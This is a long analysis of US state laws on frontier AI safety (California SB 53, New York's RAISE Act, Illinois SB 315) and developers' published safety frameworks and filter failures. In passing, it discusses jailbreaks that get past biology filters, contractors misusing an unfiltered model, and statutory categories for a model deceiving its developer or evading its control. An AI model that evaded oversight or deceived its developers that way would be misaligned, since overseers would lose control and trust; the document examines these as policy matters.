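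- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the scale of harm and at least one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists them as if any one were enough.

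The second kind of conduct excludes much cybercrime. If a gang uses a model to write malware but directs the attack itself, the risk is probably not "catastrophic" under the Act, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The EU Code's definition of cyber offence has no such limit. OpenAI's Critical threshold fits the California definition fairly well, because it concerns a model that can attack well-defended systems without human intervention. A less capable model that makes skilled hackers much faster may fall outside that definition.

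The Act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, unless the source is another foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind the Act covers). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that information is already available. This exclusion is narrower than some marginal-risk clauses in developers' own frameworks, which include other companies' models in the baseline.

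The Act specifies the scale of harm but not its probability. A risk must be "material", which the Act does not define. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine which risks a developer's framework must cover, but not how much of those risks may remain.

### What the framework must contain

The main duties are now in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Four matter most for a model whose dangerous capabilities cannot be excluded:

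- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations it applies on the basis of those assessments;
- how it reviews the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations.

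The other six are technical standards and best practices, updates to the framework, security of unreleased weights, response to incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

The framework must address each subject, but the Act does not prescribe how. In biology, a developer could choose a threshold like Anthropic's CB-1, which concerns help for people with basic training, or only a much higher one like CB-2. The developer could commission months of outside testing or a few days.

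The review of mitigations looks most like the acceptance determination in the EU Code, but SB 53 only requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate. The Act does not define "adequate" or prohibit a release when the developer finds its safeguards inadequate. A developer is bound by such a prohibition only if its own framework contains one.

The Act also lets developers decide how their frameworks treat uncertainty about whether a model has reached a threshold. Some frameworks might require extra safeguards only once a model "has reached" the threshold. To show a breach, the state would then have to prove that the model had reached it, which may be impossible if the only available test is saturated. If the framework instead requires the safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, the state could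 show a breach with the same evidence. A precautionary rule like the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 is therefore enforceable in California if a large developer puts it in its framework.

### What the developer must report

A large developer has several things to publish or send to the state:

| Document | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Changed framework, with reasons | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
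| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

The transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The summaries can be much less detailed than the Model Report that the EU's AI Office receives.

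Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act does not expressly entitle any official to ask for it.

"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company therefore does not have to publish a transparency report. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that internal use. The Office has to protect these summaries from unauthorised access, but the Act does not require it to review them or empower it to act on them. An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk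 assessments public.

The Act's definition of a critical safety incident omits most safeguard failures. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that defeats every filter becomes a critical safety incident only if someone uses it to cause catastrophic harm. A developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, when an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt.

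### What makes the promises binding

Two provisions give these documents legal force. The first requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. Before SB 53, a developer that departed from its voluntary safety policy faced mainly embarrassment. Now the departure is a violation, even if no one is harmed. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that without it developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

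The second provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements. For every frontier developer, the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents that the Act requires, so a blog post or an interview could violate it. Omissions can also make a statement misleading. For example, a developer might mislead readers by reporting a filter's success against simple requests without disclosing that skilled testers got past it every time.

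There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere but careless statement does not qualify. The exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a failure to comply with the framework, even if the failure was an honest mistake.

A developer that breaks either provision, fails to publish or send a compliant document, or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so people who believe a company has violated its framework have to persuade that office to act. The Act does not define how to count violations, which could matter a great deal if a company broke the same promise with every release.

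The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just qualifies as a large developer, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The trade associations considered even $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

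The penalty is the only remedy the Act provides for these violations. The Act does not authorise the Attorney General to block a release or order a company to withdraw a model.

SB 53 does not provide for inspections. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that there is no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Legislators had removed a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030.

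The whistleblower rules prohibit retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are protected if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. The Assembly committee notes that amendments removed contractors from these protections, although the FPF explainer states that they are covered. Without contractors, the rules leave out many of the outside testers whose job is to attack a model's safeguards.

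### A model that crosses its developer's own threshold

In a hypothetical case, a large developer's framework sets a biology threshold of 50% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting tasks. If a model exceeds it, the framework requires "safeguards that we judge adequate" before release. A new model scores 62%. The developer adds a filter that stops 80% of harmful requests in its own tests, and its safety team sincerely judges this adequate. Two weeks after the model's release, outside researchers find a jailbreak that nearly always works.

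The filter was weak even before the jailbreak. Someone who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one past it. The company may nevertheless have met all its duties:

| Duty | Has the company met it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework with thresholds and mitigations | Yes. |
| Review the safeguards before deployment | Yes, if it followed the review that its framework describes. |
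| Publish a transparency report | Yes, if the report came out by the release date and summarised the assessments and results. |
| Comply with the framework | Yes, because it applied safeguards that it judged adequate. |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement | It depends on what the company said about the filter. |
| Report critical safety incidents | The jailbreak alone does not trigger this duty. |

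Suppose the company wrote that its filter had stopped 80% of harmful requests and that it considered this enough. That statement would be true, though it might alarm readers. If the company instead wrote that its safeguards "reliably prevent" help with biological weapons, the Attorney General could argue that this was materially false. The company would reply that it believed the claim, but it would also have to show that the belief was reasonable, which would be difficult when the filter had let through one in five harmful requests in the company's own tests. The violation would be the statement about the filter, since releasing the model with such a weak filter would still be lawful.

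The company could also break a procedural promise. If it promised two weeks of outside testing in its framework and allowed only one, it did not comply, even if testers would have found nothing in the second week.

A stronger promise about release would change the case:

| Promise in the framework | Release with the 80% filter |
|---|---|
| Apply safeguards that the company judges adequate | No breach, if the judgement was genuine |
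| Release only if the safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests | Breach |
| Never release a model that passes the threshold | Breach, however good the safeguards are |

In the second and third rows, the safety team's sincerity is no defence, although it might reduce the penalty. The Attorney General would only have to show that the release did not match the promise, not that the model was dangerous or that the filter was inadequate by some general standard. But the Act provides only for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation after the fact, and the model could stay on the market.

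The company could also drop the 95% rule, since SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it did so the day before release, it might argue that it had complied with the framework then in force, even if the public did not see the change for another four weeks. The Attorney General could reply that a developer must comply with its published framework, which was still the old version. The Act does not settle the point. The EU Code's two-week deadline for approving a framework before release gives a signatory less room to make such a late change.

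Under SB 53, a precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one. The Attorney General can more easily check whether a developer met a promised 95% success rate than whether it followed its own judgement. Publicity may still encourage developers to make precise promises, since customers, journalists and competitors can read the frameworks and see which companies have promised almost nothing.

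### What California has added since

Later guidance has not filled the gap. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting portal page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), explains what developers and the public can submit but sets no standard for the contents. The Act allows Cal OES to make regulations accepting equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but it does not authorise any agency to decide what developers must commit to in their frameworks. A binding standard would therefore need new legislation.

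*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. On verification, ARI's reading is closer to the statute. Officials receive summaries and incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but the Act gives nobody a right to test a model.

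In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and meet standards of independence (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Neither law requires developers to have an audit. California had not enacted any such requirement as of July, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

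Newsom then ordered officials to study stronger rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order followed several hacking incidents involving AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, asked for recommendations on four possible changes: auditors inside developers' laboratories, independent verification of frameworks and risk assessments, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a definition of critical safety incidents that includes more cases of lost control.

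The resulting proposals go further than the order. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California dated 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Most of these recommendations would need the Legislature's approval. Moses points out that new California laws usually take effect the following January unless they pass as urgent measures, which requires a two-thirds vote.

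## New York, Illinois and the dropped ban on unreasonably risky models

In 2024, before SB 53, California's Legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, instead proposed the transparency and whistleblower rules that became the core of SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

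By then New York's legislature had passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act. As passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required them to have "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk before deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment in March 2026 that replaced it with a law much like California's, so neither state now has the ban.

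### How the test would have treated an uncertain capability

The New York version defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. As under SB 53, the definition would mostly have excluded attacks directed by human hackers.

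The Act did not define "unreasonable". The ban concerned risk, so the Attorney General would have had to prove only that releasing a model created an unreasonable risk of it helping someone build a weapon, not that the model could do so. Doubt about the capability would have lowered that risk without removing it. Under SB 53, a developer that is unsure whether its model has a capability must apply safeguards only if its own framework requires them in that case.

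American courts often judge reasonableness by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In a well-known formula from a 1947 case, it is unreasonable to omit a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act adopted this formula, but it shows how a court might have handled doubt. Suppose a better filter costs $5 million a year. If the model really can help with a weapon, the filter cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1%. An attack would kill 1,000 people, and the court values each life at $10 million, so *L* is $10 billion.

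If the model certainly has the capability, the filter prevents $90 million of expected harm a year. If there is only a 30% chance that it does, the filter prevents $27 million, still far more than it costs. The developer could reasonably leave the filter out only if that chance were below about 6%.

The court would have found it harder to decide whether the developer could release the model even with the better filter. It would have had to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of release, using estimates that nobody can make well and without a figure in the statute to guide it.

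In a case about biological weapons, the developer could also have replied that someone else made the weapon. The RAISE Act made the developer responsible for another person's acts only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the acts were a foreseeable result of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The last condition would have made the quality of the safeguards central to the case. SB 53 lets developers judge that quality themselves, but under the RAISE Act, New York's Attorney General could have argued that a filter that let through one in five harmful requests was not an appropriate safeguard, whatever the developer believed.

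The Attorney General could have sought an injunction as well as a penalty, so a judge could have ordered a company to stop offering a model. "Deploy" also covered most of a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the state might have been able to act before a public release.

The ban fell just short of a demonstration regime, because developers did not have to prove anything to an official beforehand and the state would have had to prove a violation. It was stricter than the EU Code in one respect, since a court would have decided how much risk was too much. The state would also have had some evidence, because developers had to describe their tests for unreasonable risk in detail and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The Attorney General could demand a nearly unredacted copy of the safety protocol, though the Act did not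 expressly grant access to the test records.

### What New York removed and kept

When Hochul signed the Act, she wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. She added that legislators had agreed to change it. Her criticism had some basis, because the Act did not define capability tiers, prescribe specific tests or set a maximum level of risk. But the amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the safety standard instead of making it more specific.

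The ban may have been in force for about a week. The 2025 text was to take effect 90 days after it became law, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates its enactment to 19 December. It would then have taken effect on 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, which delayed the law's start to 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly outside audit when it was introduced in March, but the version that passed in June required only the developer's own annual review. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists the audit among the duties that the later amendment dropped, but the June version had already removed it.

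| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Injunctions for breaking the safety rules | Yes | Yes | Not provided for |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of the cost of computing for training | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |
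| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The amendment also narrowed the incidents that a developer must report, so far fewer safeguard failures now qualify. The 2025 text included any "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, which could have covered a jailbreak that defeated every filter. New York now uses California's definition, which excludes such a jailbreak until someone uses it to cause catastrophic harm. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

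In place of the safety standard, large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, much as under SB 53. They must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before they build, release or run a frontier model in the state. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a developer can meet this condition on release however dangerous its model is.

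### Whether New York could require evidence on safeguards

A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the law. It will receive incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Unlike the agency that administers SB 53, it will also have broad power to make rules.

The New York State Assembly's text of the amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law. The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as reporting what happened after an incident or sending frameworks to the office.

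The office could probably use this power to demand evidence on safeguards. A large developer must already describe in detail how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. A rule could require the summary to state, for example, the share of harmful requests that got past the filters, how long skilled testers spent trying to get past them, and whether the testers had a version of the model without refusal training. The office might also interpret "in detail" to mean that a framework must state which test results would count as adequate. The developer would still choose that standard, but would then have to comply with it.

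The office would have a weaker legal position if it chose the figure itself. A rule that filters must stop 95% of harmful requests, or that a developer must wait for the office to accept its evidence, would go beyond reporting and publication. It would also restore much of what the legislature had just repealed. A developer could base a fairly strong challenge on *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a state health agency had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on their own.

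The office could require a developer to report the evidence it has, or to state that it has none. An order to run a particular new test is less clearly a reporting requirement, although some developers might prefer running the test to publishing a statement that they have no evidence.

DWT notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. The law lets the department make rules about safeguards but does not require it to.

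### What an Illinois auditor must judge

Illinois adopted the kind of audit that New York had dropped. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or have an audit until 2028. The framework requirement and the definition of catastrophic risk closely follow SB 53, while the deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, as in New York.

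Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10, which requires the developer to publish a framework, comply with it, issue transparency reports and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but under the Act's text it does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

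The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. That assessment covers whether the developer has given the senior staff responsible for compliance real power to do the job.

These audits are meant to confirm that companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough or whether the developer chose sensible thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the audits "safety audits of frontier AI models", which overstates their scope.

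The auditor's possible findings therefore depend heavily on what the developer has promised. A missed numerical target is a clear deviation to report, but if the framework only requires safeguards that the developer judges adequate, the auditor can check little more than whether the developer made that judgement in the way it had described.

An auditor can also examine safeguards through the ban on misleading statements. If a company writes that its filters "reliably prevent" help with biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance with all of Section 10 should want to see the test results behind that claim. This may be the strongest routine check on safeguards in the three state laws, although a company can lower its risk of violating the ban by claiming less.

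Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes operate as intended. That description is fair, but a process can operate as intended and still approve a weak filter.

Illinois prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer still chooses the auditor and may pay it an ordinary fee.

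The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention a right to test the model. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about a filter requires access to the filter, but the developer might offer only its own test logs.

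Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act does not expressly entitle either office to the unredacted report. If the developer removes the details of a jailbreak for security reasons, officials may learn that a safeguard failed without learning how badly.

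An audit also does not have to come before a release, so a model released just after one audit could be in use for most of a year before the next. A bad report does not take the model off the market, but it could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's Attorney General can bring a similar case, but without a yearly expert report to draw on.

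### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state's own, but only if the federal law has equivalent requirements, including independent audits. Similar clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting. The states adopted these clauses voluntarily, but the Trump administration and some members of Congress want federal law to displace state rules whether or not the states agree, which is known as preemption.

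Congress twice failed to preempt state AI laws before President Trump tried executive action (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026). Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order cannot itself repeal a state law. To block one, a court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

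In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hayden reports that the White House has cited the RAISE Act as an example of the state laws it wants to displace. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no authority to override state law.

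This pressure has had some effect. Colorado rewrote its Act in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the executive order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but finds that it did not stop laws in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois enacted its law seven months after the order.

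Congress could override the states more securely. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The GW centre says the draft essentially makes the three states' approach federal.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the same two representatives, would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. These areas cover most of what the three states require. If "new" means adopted after the bill becomes law, the existing statutes might survive, but a later New York rule requiring evidence on safeguards might not. A ban on unreasonably risky releases does not clearly fall under any of the three areas,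 so a state might still be able to enact one.

Trahan has since proposed more protection for the states. A summary she published on 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would stand and federal law would override weaker ones. Illinois could then keep its audits if the federal law had none. It could be difficult to decide which law is more protective if, for example, federal law required government testing and a state required a private audit.

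None of the federal measures had become a statute by the end of November 2026. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, the same month the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

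## What developers have reported since the rules took effect

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a safety framework and reports on models whose dangerous capabilities they could not rule out. Signatories of the EU Code send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so outsiders mostly have to judge the companies by the published documents. Some of the most revealing admissions in them were not clearly required by any law.

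### OpenAI's framework for California and the EU

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, it said that its older Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical thresholds, remained the foundation of its approach.

The new framework has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. That baseline is fairly strict because it predates today's chatbots, so OpenAI cannot discount its model's help on the grounds that a rival's model offers the same. A model reaches Tier 3 if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological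 threat from start to finish without human intervention.

OpenAI decides in advance which test scores indicate that a model may have reached a tier. It acknowledges that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not establish that the model has it. Experts' attempts to misuse the model and more expensive outside tests can add evidence before OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment".

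OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. This is the right precautionary rule for models with uncertain capabilities, but OpenAI only gives it as an example of past practice and does not promise to repeat it, so California's Attorney General would find it hard to base a case on that sentence.

Another passage of OpenAI's framework commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. SB 53 makes this commitment binding, but the framework does not define the acceptable level. To enforce this, the Attorney General would probably have to show that OpenAI itself had judged the risk too high or had not judged it at all.

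The public text falls short of the EU Code's requirements in several places:

| The Code requires | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|
| Tiers for all four specified risks | Has tiers for three of them, and describes most of those for loss of control as "exploratory". It has none for harmful manipulation. |
| At least one tier that the model has not reached | Its highest cyber tier has almost the same definition as the Critical threshold, which GPT-6 Astra meets. |
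| Safeguards for each tier | Promises "appropriate" safeguards that fit the model's capability, but does not list them by tier. |
| External evaluators for each risk, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts. |

OpenAI may still be complying with the Code despite these gaps, because the full framework it must send to the AI Office could fill them. Under California's SB 53, the public document is itself the framework, but the law does not require any of the four items in the table, so OpenAI can legally omit them.

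Keeping two frameworks also affects what the state can enforce. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in that document, it would not necessarily violate the framework that SB 53 makes binding, although the ban on misleading statements would still apply. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, and its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 refers to both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

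On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI published its own account of how its practices match the Code. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists testing before release, system cards, a network of outside testers, published rules for model behaviour, and work with the US and British government testing institutes. It also describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives legitimate defenders access to advanced cyber capabilities. These practices are relevant to the Code, but the document does not go through the Code's measures. It says that OpenAI tests its safeguards but gives no test results, so readers cannot tell how often the safeguards fail.

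### Anthropic's evidence on its biological filters

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted users and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability, which concerns known weapons, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel ones. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the release, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. The case for release therefore depended on safeguards for known weapons and, for novel ones, on the argument that the models lacked the capability.

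Anthropic reports in an earlier version of the card that, on ordinary benchmarks, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its filters do not trigger, and about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, where they do. This suggests that the filters remove much of the newer model's advantage in the areas they cover. The results do not measure how hard the filters are to get around, because ordinary benchmarks do not include attempts to defeat them.

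*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic changed the biology filter after launch. The company consulted experts, revised its description of what the filter should allow, and retrained the filter to block many fewer harmless requests. It checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful biology and for research that could also serve harmful ends. Biologists had good reason to want this change, but results from attacks on the old filter do not automatically apply to the new one, so Anthropic would need to test resistance to attacks again.

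### Eleven months without the filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models to produce training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details from Anthropic's August Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious traffic.

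Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an actor could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance in red-teaming.

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

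That review is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Sonnet 5 may have missed some harmful conversations. The red-teaming transcripts are also where an attacker in such a job would most easily go unnoticed, since harmful requests are part of the work. If one of the 378 had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have missed it with probability

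1 − 30/378 ≈ 92%.

If there had been ten, the sample would still have missed them all about 43% of the time.

After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access the day it learned of it, and nobody took the model's weights.

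Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the gap was still open. The company now concedes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so comparing companies by the failures they admit would penalise the one that had looked hardest for them.

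SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to disclose either failure. Letting contractors help train a model does not count as deployment, and a missing filter alone is not a critical safety incident. The February rating is harder to judge because the law bans misleading statements. Even if Anthropic made the statement in good faith, it would have to show that not checking the platforms was reasonable.

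Under the EU Code, the discovery would be a strong reason to reopen any Model Report that relied on those filters. The AI Office would then receive an update, but the public might not see it.

### A threshold with new wording

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may significantly help those attackers, but concludes that the models do not meet the new threshold.

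Under the old wording, therefore, Anthropic might not have been able to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold. Its inability argument for novel weapons now depends partly on this change. The new wording is defensible, because "significantly help" is vague and experts can at least compare a model's advice with a specialist's. But a model could make novel weapons more likely without replacing a specialist, for example by helping several moderately skilled people work much faster.

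In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi accepts replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. The commentator thinks developers change or work around a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and take precautions when a model seems dangerous even if it has not technically crossed one. The second habit is reassuring, but both make it harder for outsiders to predict from a threshold what a company will do.

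Cyberattack is not one of the August report's main categories of risk, which thezvi finds odd. In its September system card, Anthropic said Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. As a signatory of the EU Code, Anthropic must assess cyber offence for the AI Office, but it can choose which risks to cover in a voluntary report.

### What outsiders saw and what Anthropic withheld

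Outside review of these reports has been partial. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original review and one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. The review was a serious check, but it did not cover the biological safeguards, where the gap was.

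Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review and approve the reviewers, according to the company's record of policy changes. The Trust did not request a review for the August report.

Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. It called the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when a less detailed account was possible. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but still left the incident out. A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer, but because this one had access to internal records, readers learned what kind of information was missing.

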